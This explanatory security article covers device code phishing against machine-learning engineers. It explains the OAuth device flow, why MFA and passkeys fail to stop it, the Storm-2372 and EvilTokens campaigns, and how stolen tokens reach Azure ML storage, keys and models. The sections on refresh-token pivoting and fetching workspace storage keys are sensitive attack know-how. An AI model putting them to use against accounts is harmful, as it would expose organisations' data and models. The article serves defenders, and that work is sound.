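# Device code phishing against cloud machine-learning engineers: how stolen access tokens expose training data and trained models, and how to prevent it

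## Device code sign-in, access tokens and machine-learning workspaces

In device code phishing, an attacker starts a sign-in to a cloud service and gets somebody else to approve it on the provider's genuine sign-in page. The provider then sends the attacker access tokens, which are short-lived credentials that cloud services accept as proof of who is calling and what they may do. A machine-learning engineer's tokens can give access to the workspace where an organisation keeps its training data and trained models. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes one such attack, which IBM's X-Force Red team carried out for a client. It began with device code phishing of a data scientist and ended with a tampered model in that person's Azure Machine Learning workspace.

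### Delegated access in OAuth

Device code sign-in is one part of OAuth 2.0, a set of rules that lets a person allow a program to act for them without giving it their password. Microsoft lists four parties in OAuth 2.0. The resource owner is normally the user. The client is the application that wants access. The authorization server checks who the user is and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and accepts or refuses those tokens.

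Suppose an engineer runs a command to list her team's training jobs. She is the user, and the command-line program is the client. Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, is the authorization server, and Azure Machine Learning is the protected service. The program never receives her password. Instead, it gets a token from Entra ID and attaches it to every request, and Azure Machine Learning uses the token to determine whether to allow access. The term "resource owner" doesn't quite fit her, because the jobs and data belong to her employer and she is letting the program use her own permission to access them.

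On a laptop this takes seconds. The client opens a browser, she signs in, and the authorization server redirects the browser to an address where the client picks up the result. The redirect works only if the browser and the client can reach each other, usually because they run on the same machine. A television with no proper browser needs another way to sign in, as does a data-centre server with no screen.

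### How a device code sign-in runs

*OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) specifies a two-device sign-in for such machines. The document is RFC 8628 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Michael Jones, who co-wrote it, noted on the blog self-issued that the pattern was already in wide use before it was standardised.

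The flow requires a device that is online, can make outgoing web requests and can show an address and a code, and a user who has a second device with a browser. Denniss and colleagues had smart TVs, picture frames and printers in mind, and they state that the flow should not replace browser sign-in on capable devices such as smartphones. A cloud training machine may be the most powerful computer its user ever uses, but like those simpler devices it has no browser, and it meets all four requirements.

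Suppose the engineer has connected from her laptop to a machine of this kind, a Linux computer with several graphics processors, and sees only a text terminal. She runs the sign-in command there. The program on the training machine sends the authorization server its client identifier, a public label for the application, and a scope, the list of permissions it wants. RFC 8628 makes the scope optional, but Microsoft requires it. Nothing in the request identifies the engineer. The client identifier doesn't reliably identify the program either, because software on a user's device can seldom keep a secret, and Denniss and colleagues warn that other programs can impersonate the real one.

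The authorization server replies with two codes and the details needed to use them:

| Part of the reply | Purpose | Denniss and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device code | Lets the client collect the tokens | Required | Required |
| User code | Lets the user point to the waiting session | Required | Required |
| Verification address | Page where the user types the code | Required; short and easy to remember | Required |
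| Complete address | Same page with the user code already in the link, for example in a QR code | Optional | Not supported |
| Expiry | Seconds until both codes stop working | Required; 1,800 in the worked example | 900 by default |
| Polling interval | Shortest wait between the client's requests for tokens | Optional; 5 seconds if absent | A number of seconds |

Both codes refer to the same session, but only the device code is worth stealing from the engineer's machine, because whoever holds it can collect the tokens once she has approved the sign-in. The server therefore makes it long and random, and the client does not display it. The user code has to be short because a person types it. Denniss and colleagues suggest eight characters drawn from 20 consonants, with vowels left out so that no code accidentally spells a word. That gives 20^8 combinations, about 25.6 billion. If the server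 allows five attempts before the code expires, a guesser's chance is 5/20^8, or roughly one in five billion. Even a correct guess would not give the guesser the engineer's access, because they would be approving her machine with their own account, and she would be signed in as them. A phishing attacker does not need to guess, because they start the session themselves and receive both codes from the server.

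The program now prints the address and the user code in the terminal. A sample session in Arm's developer guide *Azure Authentication* shows Microsoft's device sign-in address and a nine-character code on a remote Ubuntu machine. The engineer opens the address in her laptop's browser, signs in as usual, with a second factor if her organisation requires one, and types the code. The server uses the code, which is the only link between the two devices, to find the waiting session. It should then tell her what she is about to approve and let her accept or decline. Denniss and colleagues require only that the user starts at the verification address and supplies the code at some stage; each provider designs the rest and may add security checks.

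Meanwhile, the training machine polls the server for its tokens, meaning that it sends repeated requests, because the protocol is designed to work without incoming connections to the device. About every five seconds, the program sends the device code and its client identifier to the token endpoint, the server address that issues tokens. Until the engineer finishes signing in, the server usually returns "authorization_pending", and the program waits and tries again. The server may instead return "slow_down", which also means that she has not finished but adds five seconds to the wait before each later request. If she declines, the program receives "access_denied" (at Microsoft, "authorization_declined") and stops. If she takes too long, it receives "expired_token" and has to start again with new codes. With Microsoft's 15-minute limit and a five-second interval, the program can make about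 180 requests.

Once she approves, Microsoft answers the client's next request with an access token and its type, scope and lifetime. If the client asked for the "offline_access" scope, Microsoft also sends a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. If the client asked for "openid", the response includes an ID token, which identifies the signed-in user to the client. All of this goes to the machine with the device code. The browser on her laptop shows a message telling her to return to her device.

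With device code sign-in, a legitimate user never enters her password on a training machine that colleagues may share. She can also complete her organisation's full sign-in, including the second factor, on another device when the training machine can't display the sign-in pages.

### Access, refresh and primary refresh tokens

The client presents the access token to the protected service. Microsoft classes it as a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. The service checks that the token is genuine and still valid, but not that the machine presenting it is the one that received it.

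An access token's audience and scope limit what it can do. The audience is the service that should accept the token, and Microsoft records it in a field called "aud". According to Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims*, a service must compare that field with its own identity before it trusts anything else in the token, so a token for one service should fail at another. The scope limits which actions the token allows. For example, a client with the scope "User.Read" can read the signed-in user's profile but cannot change it. The engineer's own permissions also limit the client, which cannot do anything on her behalf that she could not do herself.

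Access tokens expire after about an hour. The client keeps a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to enter a new code each time. When the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server, the server returns a new access token and a new refresh token. Microsoft ties each refresh token to one user and one client, but not to a particular service or tenant (an organisation's own directory in Entra ID), so the client can exchange the same refresh token for access tokens to several services, wherever it has permission. The audience rule therefore restricts each access token but not the refresh token used to obtain it. Microsoft tells developers to delete the old refresh token securely when they receive a new one, but it does not revoke the old one, so copies in two places can both keep working.

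Microsoft has a third credential, the primary refresh token, which works differently from an ordinary refresh token. According to Microsoft's *What is a Primary Refresh Token?*, Entra ID issues it to a user on a device registered in the organisation's directory. A broker, the part of the operating system that handles sign-ins for applications, then uses it to obtain tokens for multiple applications without asking the user to sign in each time. If the user passed multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides a password, those tokens can include a record of it.

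A primary refresh token comes with a session key. On Windows, a security chip in the computer protects the key, the broker signs its requests with it, and Entra ID rejects requests without the right signature. Microsoft calls this proof of possession. A thief who copied only the token could not sign requests, a protection that bearer tokens lack. Android is an exception to the rule on registration because users can get a primary refresh token on an unregistered device, but that token will not satisfy Conditional Access rules (Entra's rules for allowing, blocking or adding conditions to a sign-in) that depend on the state of the device.

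In Microsoft's documentation, the response to a device code sign-in contains no primary refresh token. The engineer's training machine receives bearer tokens, which would work just as well elsewhere unless her organisation has added its own restrictions.

### Why engineers meet device codes more often than office staff

Most office staff rarely see a device code. Their mail and document programs run on a laptop with a browser, and often an authentication broker, so the ordinary sign-in works. They might see a code when setting up a meeting-room screen.

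Engineers encounter device code sign-in because their command-line tools fall back on it when they can't open a browser. Microsoft's *Sign into Azure interactively using the Azure CLI* describes how this works in the Azure CLI, the company's command-line program for managing Azure. On recent versions of Windows, the program signs users in through the broker. On Linux and macOS, it tries to open a browser, and if that fails, it starts a device code sign-in and prints the address and code. Users can also choose device code sign-in themselves if the browser doesn't open. Microsoft's *Sign in to Azure PowerShell interactively* describes the same fallback for Azure PowerShell, another command-line tool. An engineer who signs in with her own account on a remote Linux machine without a desktop will normally get a code, because there is no browser to open.

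A Jupyter notebook is a page that mixes code, text and results. The engineer opens it in her browser, but the code often runs on a remote machine, so a sign-in that starts in that code may be unable to open a window on her laptop. Code editors that connect to remote machines have the same problem.

The work also requires many sign-ins. Besides the Azure Machine Learning website, Microsoft offers a Python library and extensions to the Azure CLI and the VS Code editor. Engineers who automate model training spend much of their time in these tools. The command-line instructions in Microsoft's *Work with registered models in Azure Machine Learning* start with a sign-in to Azure. A new or rebuilt training machine has no stored credentials, so its user signs in again. At each sign-in, the Azure CLI stores a refresh token on the machine.

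This is an inference from how the tools behave, not a count of sign-ins. Engineers do not always need the flow, because a managed identity, an account that the cloud gives to a machine or job, lets a program work without a person signing in. But where engineers use the flow habitually, it matters for security, because a request to type a short code into a genuine Microsoft page seems routine to them.

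### The parts of a workspace

An Azure Machine Learning workspace groups a team's training jobs, datasets, models and the endpoints that serve finished models, and holds the settings for networking and access, according to Microsoft's *What is an Azure Machine Learning workspace?*. Microsoft says it also keeps a history of every training run, including logs, measurements, outputs and a snapshot of the scripts. Much of the content is stored in other Azure resources that come with the workspace: a storage account for files, a key vault for secrets, and a container registry if the team builds its own software environments. Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI also have model registries, though the credentials can differ. Two of the SageMaker attacks that Hawkins describes begin with Amazon access keys left in public code repositories and don't involve an OAuth token.

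A datastore is a saved connection to storage. Microsoft defines it as a reference to an existing storage account, so it holds no data itself, though the account may hold anything from a folder of images to years of business records. The connection can use a stored secret, such as an account key, or the Entra identity of the person or machine asking for the data. Microsoft's *az ml datastore* explains that the workspace's key vault keeps any such secret, so engineers need not paste it into their scripts. Every workspace starts with four datastores in its default storage account. One holds uploaded data and copies of job code, another holds the files of notebooks and compute instances, a third is an alternative place for uploads, and the last holds measurements and models. Engineers can also give a dataset a friendly name, called a "data asset", without moving the data. Microsoft likens this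 to a browser bookmark. Microsoft also notes that somebody with rights to the underlying storage can access it directly, without using the datastore.

Compute refers to the machines that run the code. A compute instance is a single machine, which suits notebooks and small experiments. A compute cluster grows and shrinks with the jobs engineers send it, and with serverless compute, Azure manages the machines. A team can also attach a virtual machine created elsewhere in Azure, and the engineer's remote training machine might be one of these. Microsoft notes that the users of a workspace share its compute, apart from their own local computers. These machines need access to data and code, and they tend to accumulate both. Hawkins reports finding credentials for other systems in training machines' environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), and notes that the machines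 can also hold copies of the training code.

Model artefacts are the files that training produces. The most valuable are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts to give the model its abilities. The configuration files and metadata that come with them describe how to load the model and what software it needs. According to Microsoft, a model saved with MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking training runs, is a folder containing the model file, a description of the model and lists of the software it depends on. Somebody with the whole folder can generally run the model on their own hardware, without access to the workspace. Artefacts first appear among the outputs of the job that trained the model, according to Microsoft's *Register an MLflow model*. A team that runs a hundred experiments may have a hundred sets of outputs in storage, including versions it never meant to use.

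The model registry is a catalogue of models. An engineer registers a model from a job's output, a datastore or a local file, and the registry gives it a name and a version number, which rises by one each time somebody registers another model under that name. She can later change only the description and tags; any other change needs a new version. Archiving a model hides it from the usual lists, but Microsoft notes that people can still use it. The registry typically contains the best-performing models from training. Hawkins points out that this helps an attacker choose a target, because artefact storage may hold every experiment, while the registry lists the ones the team thought worth keeping. Some organisations also put models in a shared registry, which makes them available to several workspaces, possibly in different regions, as Microsoft's *Manage Azure Machine Learning registries* explains.

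## How the phishing works and why multi-factor authentication does not stop it

In device code phishing, the sign-in runs as the provider designed it, except that an attacker makes the first request.

### The same sign-in, begun by an attacker

The attacker's computer sends Microsoft the same opening request that the engineer's training machine sent. An ordinary program can send it, so the computer doesn't need to be a television or a server without a screen. The attacker keeps the device code and shows the engineer the user code with some reason to type it in, such as a meeting to join or a document to open. She enters it on Microsoft's genuine page, signs in and approves the request. The attacker's computer then collects the tokens without the attacker ever seeing or needing her password.

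When the engineer signs in on her own training machine, she copies the code from one window to another and knows that the two belong together. The server receives only a request from one machine and an approval from another, linked by the user code. Nothing in the protocol proves that the person approving has any connection to the machine that will receive the tokens. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, call this an unauthenticated channel between the two devices. An attacker can obtain a code in one place and present it in another with a false explanation, which leaves the user's judgement as the only protection. Kasselman et al. add that most users are not security experts and are poorly equipped to make that judgement.

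The state of the engineer's own computer doesn't show whether the sign-in is safe either. In an ordinary browser sign-in, the tokens go to the computer the engineer is using, so it matters whether that computer is familiar and well maintained. In device code sign-in, the tokens go to another device, and Denniss and colleagues warn that signals from the approving user's device are not always relevant to whether that other device can be trusted.

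The weakness comes from the protocol, not from a fault in one company's software. Microsoft (2025) found no vulnerability in its own code behind one group's attacks. Providers differ in how much an approved device can do. *What is Device Code Phishing?* (Danielson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Huntress found that Google's version supports a narrower set of permissions than Microsoft's, which can significantly limit the damage.

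### What the standards recommend

When Denniss and colleagues standardised the flow in 2019, they described this attack, in which an attacker starts a sign-in and emails the target, telling them to visit the page and enter the code. They recommend that the page tell users they are authorizing a device and ask them to confirm that they have it with them. They also recommend that the page show details of the device, so that a user might notice a program posing as hardware. If the link already contains the code, the page can ask whether the device shows the same code.

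These measures suit a person standing in front of a television better than they suit a machine-learning engineer. Her training machine may be in a data centre in another country, so the question "Do you have this device with you?" has no obvious answer. She also expects the page to name a command-line program, and an attacker's software can imitate a real one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since published stricter guidance by Kasselman and colleagues. It was still a draft in March 2026 (IETF, 2026) but is now final as RFC 10027 and Best Current Practice 247, a category for recommended practices that have the IETF's consensus. The guidance covers every sign-in that spans two devices, including those that use QR codes or push notifications. Implementers must first assess the risk of such a sign-in, and should avoid it if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

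For the device authorization grant in particular, Kasselman and colleagues give four instructions:

- Use it only when the limits of the device or system rule out other cross-device protocols.
- Avoid it when the protected resources are sensitive, high-value or business-critical.
- Always add other safeguards, such as a check that the devices are close together or a rule that only pre-registered devices may start the flow.
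- Do not use it when the person is approving on the same device that is asking for access.

The second instruction covers a workspace with confidential training data and unreleased models. The fourth is easier to overlook. If the Azure command-line program can't open a browser on an engineer's laptop, it gives her a code, which she may well type into a browser on the same laptop. The guidance advises against this use and recommends the ordinary browser sign-in instead.

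The safeguard that Kasselman and colleagues put first is checking that the devices are close together, because an attacker who sends codes to people all over the world is rarely near any of them. This check is a poor fit for cloud training because a phone can't reach a data-centre server by Bluetooth, and comparing locations could reject an honest engineer whose server is in another region. Attackers can also fake a location. The group described in Microsoft's 2025 report used proxies, which relay internet traffic, in regions that suited its targets.

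Two other measures in the guidance fit better. The authorization server can issue codes only to devices that the organisation has registered, or only to machines on a trusted network. An outside attacker then never gets a code to send. An attacker might still take over a registered device or get into the network, but both measures take effect before the engineer has to decide anything.

### Checking the web address

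The engineer enters the code and her password on Microsoft's own site, where the certificate is valid and the page looks the same as always. Checking the address before typing a password, as phishing training usually advises, therefore does not expose the attack.

She may still pass through a fake page before reaching the real sign-in page. In its 2026 account of a large campaign, Microsoft describes emails whose links led through hijacked legitimate sites and well-known cloud hosting services to a page the attackers controlled. That page displayed the code and a button leading to the real sign-in page. Some versions also showed an imitation browser window with a fake address bar inside the page. A careful user could notice the page's odd address. But the page generally asked for at most an email address, not a password, so a user who had learned to protect only her password might see no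 reason to stop.

Since 2021, Microsoft has also asked users to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect. Microsoft notes that phishing pages often lack this prompt and advises users to look for it. This helps users spot a counterfeit page, but in device code phishing the prompt is genuine, so seeing it is little evidence that the sign-in is safe. Users also can't tell from the application's name who is running it, so an engineer who uses the same program every day could read the prompt carefully and still approve.

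### Multi-factor authentication

MFA checks whether the person signing in owns the account, and in device code phishing the engineer who signs in does own it. She enters her password and approves the notification on her phone or touches her security key, and the server correctly verifies that she is present. It then applies her approval to the session that the code identifies, which is the attacker's.

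Danielson explains that the token the attacker receives can include a field, called a claim, recording that the engineer completed MFA. A service that requires MFA can then accept the token without a further challenge. This can happen even in an organisation that requires MFA for everything, because the engineer has already supplied the second factor.

Often the engineer doesn't even have to enter her password or second factor. Microsoft found that users who had already signed in only had to paste the code and confirm, while those without an active session also had to give their password and second factor. This makes the attack less conspicuous than one that sends repeated prompts to someone's phone. Even a stronger second factor may not be used during the sign-in.

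Adversary-in-the-middle phishing gets past MFA in a different way. The attacker puts a false site between the user and the real one, relays her password and second factor, and copies the resulting session. According to mnemonic's *EvilTokens*, device code phishing needs no such relay, because the victim completes a legitimate sign-in and the provider delivers the tokens. Okta, which sells identity services, reports signs that some attackers have moved from relays to device codes.

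Formal analysis, which uses mathematical models to look for flaws in a protocol, has found the same problem in a sign-in that users approve through a push notification. Kasselman and colleagues cite this work by Pernpruner and others, which identified a class of "implicit attacks" in which the attacker deceives the user into approving and so does not have to compromise every factor. Adding factors does little against these attacks because the user supplies them all.

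MFA still protects an account when somebody has stolen or guessed the password, and Microsoft recommends it in the same reports that describe how device code phishing gets past it.

### Passkeys

Danielson says that turning on passkeys or security keys does not automatically disable device code sign-in, so an organisation must block or restrict the flow separately. cendyne.dev's *Device OAuth Flow is Phishable* (2022) is blunter, arguing that device codes in effect bypass "unphishable" two-factor security. Both points seem to conflict with the claim some people make that passkeys block phishing, including device code phishing. Microsoft's 2026 account recommends passkeys among its general measures against phishing and credential theft, which a quick reader could take to mean that they would have stopped the campaign it describes.

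A passkey is a cryptographic key, based on the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards, that the user keeps on a phone, computer or small hardware device. It works only with the website for which the user created it, a property that Kasselman and colleagues call "origin-bound". This defeats relay phishing because the browser has no valid passkey to offer a false site, however convincing it looks.

If the engineer uses her passkey during device code phishing, it works because her browser is on Microsoft's genuine site. She has proved her identity more securely than with a password, and her credentials remain protected, but the server still sends the tokens the attacker wants to the machine that began the session.

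The first claim becomes true when a passkey sign-in *replaces* the device code. FIDO's method for this is called Cross-Device Authentication. The machine that wants access shows a QR code, which the user scans with her phone. The phone then sends out an encrypted Bluetooth signal containing the information the two devices need to connect through a web service and complete the sign-in. Receiving this signal shows that the machine is near the phone. An attacker could still email the QR code to somebody in another city, but the attacker's machine would be too far away to receive the phone's signal.

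Kasselman and colleagues say this method offers the best protection of the cross-device protocols they compare. It can be combined with ordinary browser-based OAuth to give a device such as a smart TV access without the risks of the device authorization grant. They claim that the method significantly reduces susceptibility to phishing, but not that it prevents all phishing.

The method requires Bluetooth and internet access on both devices, and the machine asking for access must support recent versions of the FIDO standards. A laptop can often meet these conditions, but a rented training server that offers only a text terminal generally can't. The engineer can therefore use a passkey on her laptop but still needs another way to give the server access, such as a managed identity.

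An organisation also gains little by offering passkeys while leaving device code sign-in available, because the attacker chooses which flow to start. Even if an engineer has used only passkeys for a year, the attacker can still request a device code and send it to her. Passkeys therefore prevent this attack only if they replace device code sign-in and the organisation disables it.

Kasselman and colleagues describe another defense, in which the server requires a phishing-resistant sign-in on the requesting machine before it issues a code. This stops the attack because the attacker cannot sign in as the engineer. They acknowledge that a machine capable of such a sign-in may not need a device code in the first place.

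### The expiry of the code

Microsoft's codes expire after 15 minutes by default, which used to be an obstacle for attackers. In older attacks, the attacker requested a code and emailed it to the target, so the attack worked only if the target read the message and finished signing in before the code expired.

In 2026, attackers requested the code only when the victim clicked the link in the email. The linked page fetched a new code from Microsoft through the attackers' server. The code's 15-minute lifetime therefore began when she opened the page, even if the email had been in her inbox for two days. The page often copied the code to her clipboard so she could paste it.

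Denniss and colleagues warned in 2019 that a short code lifetime limits the use of codes sent by email or text message but does not stop an attacker from presenting a fresh one, especially in real time. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the warning and add that a provider can shorten the lifetime only so far, because legitimate users need time to type the code, sign in and correct mistakes. Cutting it from 15 minutes to five would inconvenience a slow typist more than an attacker who creates codes on demand.

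Single-use codes also offer little protection against attacks like the 2026 campaign. They stop an attacker from sending one code to a thousand people, but in that campaign each click produced a new code.

Danielson advises users not to enter a code if they didn't start the login. This rule suits the attack better than advice about addresses, and an engineer can apply it because she normally knows whether she has just run a sign-in command. But she enters codes often and may have several sessions open at once, which makes the rule harder to follow. Kasselman and colleagues cite research showing that education reduces the risk of phishing, but they consider it insufficient here because even a trained user may be practically unable to tell a well-made attack from a legitimate request.

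### Storm-2372, from August 2024

In February 2025, Microsoft described a group it called Storm-2372, which had been active since August 2024. Its members messaged targets on WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams, posing as a prominent person in the target's field. After building some trust, they sent an invitation to an online meeting that presented the user code as the meeting ID. Targets who typed the code into the real sign-in page gave the attackers access to their accounts.

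The group then used the victim's account to send more device code lures to others in the organisation, who had less reason to suspect a message from a colleague's real address. It also searched the victim's mail for words such as "password", "credentials" and "secret", and copied the messages it found.

On 14 February 2025, Microsoft added that the group had changed its method within the previous day and was now starting the flow with the client ID of Microsoft's own authentication broker. The group used the resulting refresh token to register its own device in the victim's organisation, then used that device to obtain a primary refresh token, which a device code sign-in does not return directly. The session key that protects a primary refresh token against copying doesn't help here, because Entra ID has issued the token to the attacker's own device.

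Microsoft at first judged with moderate confidence that Storm-2372's activity aligned with Russian interests. In an update of 31 July 2026, it described the group as part of Midnight Blizzard, its name for a Russian state hacking group, and said Storm-2372 specialises in gaining initial access.

### The campaign of early 2026 and EvilTokens

Storm-2372 put effort into individual targets, but a year later criminals were running the same attack in bulk. Danielson reports that in March 2026 Huntress investigated a campaign that had affected 344 organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. The attackers collected tokens through Railway, a legitimate hosting service, and used varied lures, including construction bids, voicemail notices and documents to sign.

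Microsoft describes what appears to be the same wave of attacks, also centred on Railway. The attackers typically checked that an email address was active, then wrote to it 10 to 15 days later. They used generative AI to tailor each message to the recipient's job, and thousands of short-lived cloud machines to run the sign-ins. Microsoft says these attacks succeeded more often than earlier device code attacks because of this automation and because each code was created when the recipient clicked, though it gives no percentage.

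Both Danielson and Microsoft link the wave to EvilTokens, a service that rented out tools for these attacks. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that it launched in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Customers got 44 email themes, ready-made pages and an AI assistant that read stolen mailboxes and suggested whom to defraud. The service let people with no understanding of OAuth carry out an attack that had previously taken some skill.

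On 22 September 2026, Microsoft announced that it and its partners had disrupted the service (Microsoft, 2026, *Unmasking EvilTokens*). Microsoft counted about 1,000 criminal customers and more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Acting on a court order of 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites. They also disabled more than 175 other domains according to Kapko, or 150 according to Greig. Police in London arrested two men on 18 September and later released them on bail while the investigation continued.

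Huntress counted 344 victim organisations in one campaign it investigated, while Microsoft counted 10,000 that it could link to the whole service over about seven months. Greig describes device code phishing as one of the service's most widely used features, so some of the 12,000 inboxes may have been compromised by another method. Microsoft's figures also average little more than one inbox per organisation, which suggests that the service's customers targeted many organisations and seldom took over whole departments.

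Microsoft told Kapko that it could not estimate the total losses. It had matched 13 complaints made to the FBI, with losses totaling about $1.7 million, and considered that figure conservative because many victims never report fraud.

The technique does not depend on one service. According to Okta, the security company Push Security saw a fifteen-fold increase in device code phishing against Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year. Danielson describes another service, Kali365, whose users gained lasting access in as little as 42 seconds. Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined a control panel called ARToken that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. It includes tools for email fraud, keeping access through primary refresh tokens, and copying files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Seizing the EvilTokens websites removed one supplier but did not change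 the sign-in flow that these attacks use.

### Whom the attackers pursued

Storm-2372 targeted governments, non-governmental organisations, defence, telecommunications, health, higher education, energy, and IT services and technology in Europe, North America, Africa and the Middle East. EvilTokens customers mainly wanted money. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) lists wholesale distribution, construction, financial services, real estate, higher education and healthcare among the sectors they hit most.

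Neither Microsoft nor Danielson names machine-learning staff as a target. Universities and technology companies employ many machine-learning engineers, but a list of targeted sectors doesn't show whose accounts the attackers wanted. Microsoft reports that in the campaign of early 2026, the attackers picked out people in financial, executive or administrative roles and searched their mail for wire transfers and unpaid invoices. The data scientist in Hawkins's account was targeted in an authorised IBM test, which shows that the attack can work on such a person but not how often criminals try it.

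The attackers in the 2026 campaign compromised a large number of accounts first and then looked for valuable people among the victims, so an engineer who entered a code would have given them working tokens even if nobody had meant to target her. They used automated tools to compare victims with public profiles and company directories, and mapped each organisation's structure and permissions as soon as they had a token. They sorted victims by access to payments, but a group that wanted models could search the same pool for people with access to a workspace.

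## What a stolen token can reach in a workspace

An attacker with tokens from device code phishing can act as the engineer, but only within the engineer's permissions and only at services that accept the tokens. Hawkins and Thompson show in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* how an intruder finds out what a stolen credential can reach. The intruder checks that the credential works, then lists the workspaces it opens and the datasets and models in each one. An administrator can work out the same access before any theft by looking up the engineer's roles, the workspace's storage settings and the identities its machines use.

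### Which service accepts the token

An engineer in Azure Machine Learning uses several services, and each accepts only tokens that name it as their audience. Azure Storage, Key Vault and Azure Resource Manager therefore each require a different token. People use Resource Manager to create, list and configure Azure resources, so a thief who has only an access token for it can list the storage accounts that the engineer is allowed to see. The thief can't use that token to open files in those accounts, even if the engineer has permission to open them.

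This barrier is incomplete because some requests to Resource Manager return credentials for other services. Microsoft's *Workspaces* describes a request that returns all the keys of a workspace, including the key to its storage account and the password of its container registry. Microsoft's *Compute* describes a similar request for the secrets of a computing machine, such as storage keys and service credentials. Each request needs its own permission, which many engineers lack. If the stolen token carries the right permission, though, a thief can use it to get the storage account key and read all the files in the account, even though the token itself doesn't give access to them.

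Entra ID's sign-in logs record which application requested a token and for which service, so a defender can see which service the first stolen token worked on. A thief with only an access token can use it at that one service until it expires, but device code phishing usually gives the thief a refresh token as well.

### Exchanging the refresh token for other tokens

With the refresh token, a thief can get access tokens for any service that the client is allowed to use. A program for managing Azure can generally get tokens for storage and Key Vault too. If the engineer approved a sign-in for a chat program instead, the thief may still reach more than her chats, which a defender might not expect.

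Under the OAuth standard, only the client that received a refresh token should be able to use it, but a group of Microsoft's own applications can use each other's. *Finding Entra ID CA Bypasses* describes this group, known as the family of client IDs. Microsoft has not documented the family, and researchers knew of 38 members when the study began. Microsoft also approves these applications' permissions in advance, so no administrator has to consent to them.

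If the chat program belongs to the family, the thief can exchange its refresh token for tokens issued to another member, such as one that Microsoft allows to manage Azure. Newton (2025), in *FOCI Cross-Resource Token Pivot*, lists Exchange mail, Teams, Azure management and Key Vault among the services that a thief can reach this way without the user signing in again. Newton wrote this as a hypothesis for people who search sign-in logs and doesn't measure how often attackers do it. The application named on the approval page is therefore a poor guide to what the thief can reach, and it is safer for defenders to assume that a refresh token from any of Microsoft's own applications can lead to Azure management, storage and Key Vault.

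The exchange gives the thief more tokens, but they carry no rights beyond the engineer's own. If she has no role on a storage account, Entra ID may still issue a token for Azure Storage, but the account will reject the request. Entra ID also checks Conditional Access rules whenever it issues a new token, so a rule can block an exchange. Other companies' applications can't be part of the family, so a refresh token issued to one of them works only for that application.

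### Which roles she holds, and at what level

Azure uses role assignments to control what a user may do. Each assignment gives a person or group a role at a certain level, called a scope. The scope may be a single resource, such as a workspace, a resource group, which is a set of resources that a team manages together, or a subscription, which contains many resource groups. A role assigned at a higher level applies to everything below it.

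Microsoft's *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces* notes that the owner of a workspace may not own the resource group that contains it. An engineer's role on the resource group should concern defenders more, because it applies to the workspace and everything else in the group, which often includes the workspace's storage account, key vault and container registry.

The Contributor role gives more access when it is granted at a higher level. Contributor on a workspace alone lets an engineer run experiments, create compute clusters and deploy models. Contributor on the resource group also lets her fetch the storage account's keys directly from the account. Contributor on the subscription lets her do the same with the storage of every other team in it. Administrators sometimes grant Contributor at a high level to save time during a project's first weeks, and the engineer keeps it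 when the project grows.

Searching the workspace's access list for the engineer's name can miss some of her access. Microsoft suggests giving roles to Entra security groups, whose owners can add members without having any role on the workspace themselves. A defender therefore needs to check her group memberships and any roles assigned at levels above the workspace before concluding that she has no access.

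### Managing storage and reading files

Azure separates permission to manage a storage account from permission to read its files. Journey of the Geek's *AI Foundry* (2025) explains that management requests always depend on Entra ID and Azure roles. Requests for the files can depend on Entra roles or on the account's key.

An engineer with the Reader role on a storage account can see its settings but can't open its files. Microsoft lists separate roles for those:

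| Role on the storage account | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| Reader | See the account's settings and other metadata |
| Storage Blob Data Reader | List and read blobs, Azure's name for files in object storage |
| Storage Blob Data Contributor | Read, write and delete blobs |
| Storage File Data Privileged Reader | List and read files in shared folders, where notebooks usually lie |
| Storage File Data Privileged Contributor | Read, write and delete those files, and change who may use them |

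An engineer can therefore have broad permissions in a workspace but no role that lets them read any training files. An analyst with the Storage Blob Data Reader role but no access to the workspace could still read all the training data with an ordinary storage program. A defender who checks only the workspace's roles would miss the analyst's access.

### How a saved storage key joins the two permissions

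This separation holds only if the storage account checks the requester's identity. Microsoft says that a workspace by default uses a shared key to access its main storage account, and anyone who has the key and can connect to the account can access the data.

According to Microsoft, when an engineer reads data through a datastore with a saved credential, Azure Machine Learning checks that she has permission to fetch the datastore's secrets, and the storage account checks that the credential is valid. She does not need a storage role of her own, so a workspace role that includes permission to fetch the secrets also gives her access to the files.

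An account key gives access to the whole storage account, even if the datastore points to a single container within it. A workspace's default account holds uploaded data, notebooks, job outputs and model files. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* found that workspaces can also have datastores with credentials for data lakes and for SQL, PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. If somebody connected the company's sales database two years ago to train a forecasting model, the workspace may still have a working password for it.

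The account key also has no owner or expiry date, unlike the access token used to fetch it. It works until an administrator replaces it or turns off key access. The storage account checks the key without using Entra ID, so MFA and Conditional Access don't apply. The thief's copy still works if the security team resets the engineer's password, revokes her tokens or disables her account. The storage logs will show that somebody used a key, but not who.

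Some saved credentials expire, but on their own schedule. A shared access signature, for example, is a signed link that gives access to chosen files until a set date. Surana and Fiser, in *You Can't See Me*, recall that one such link with excessive permissions exposed 38 terabytes of data from Microsoft's AI research and let anyone with the link change files. They infer from the names of the account and its containers that the storage probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace. Using the link did not require a stolen token.

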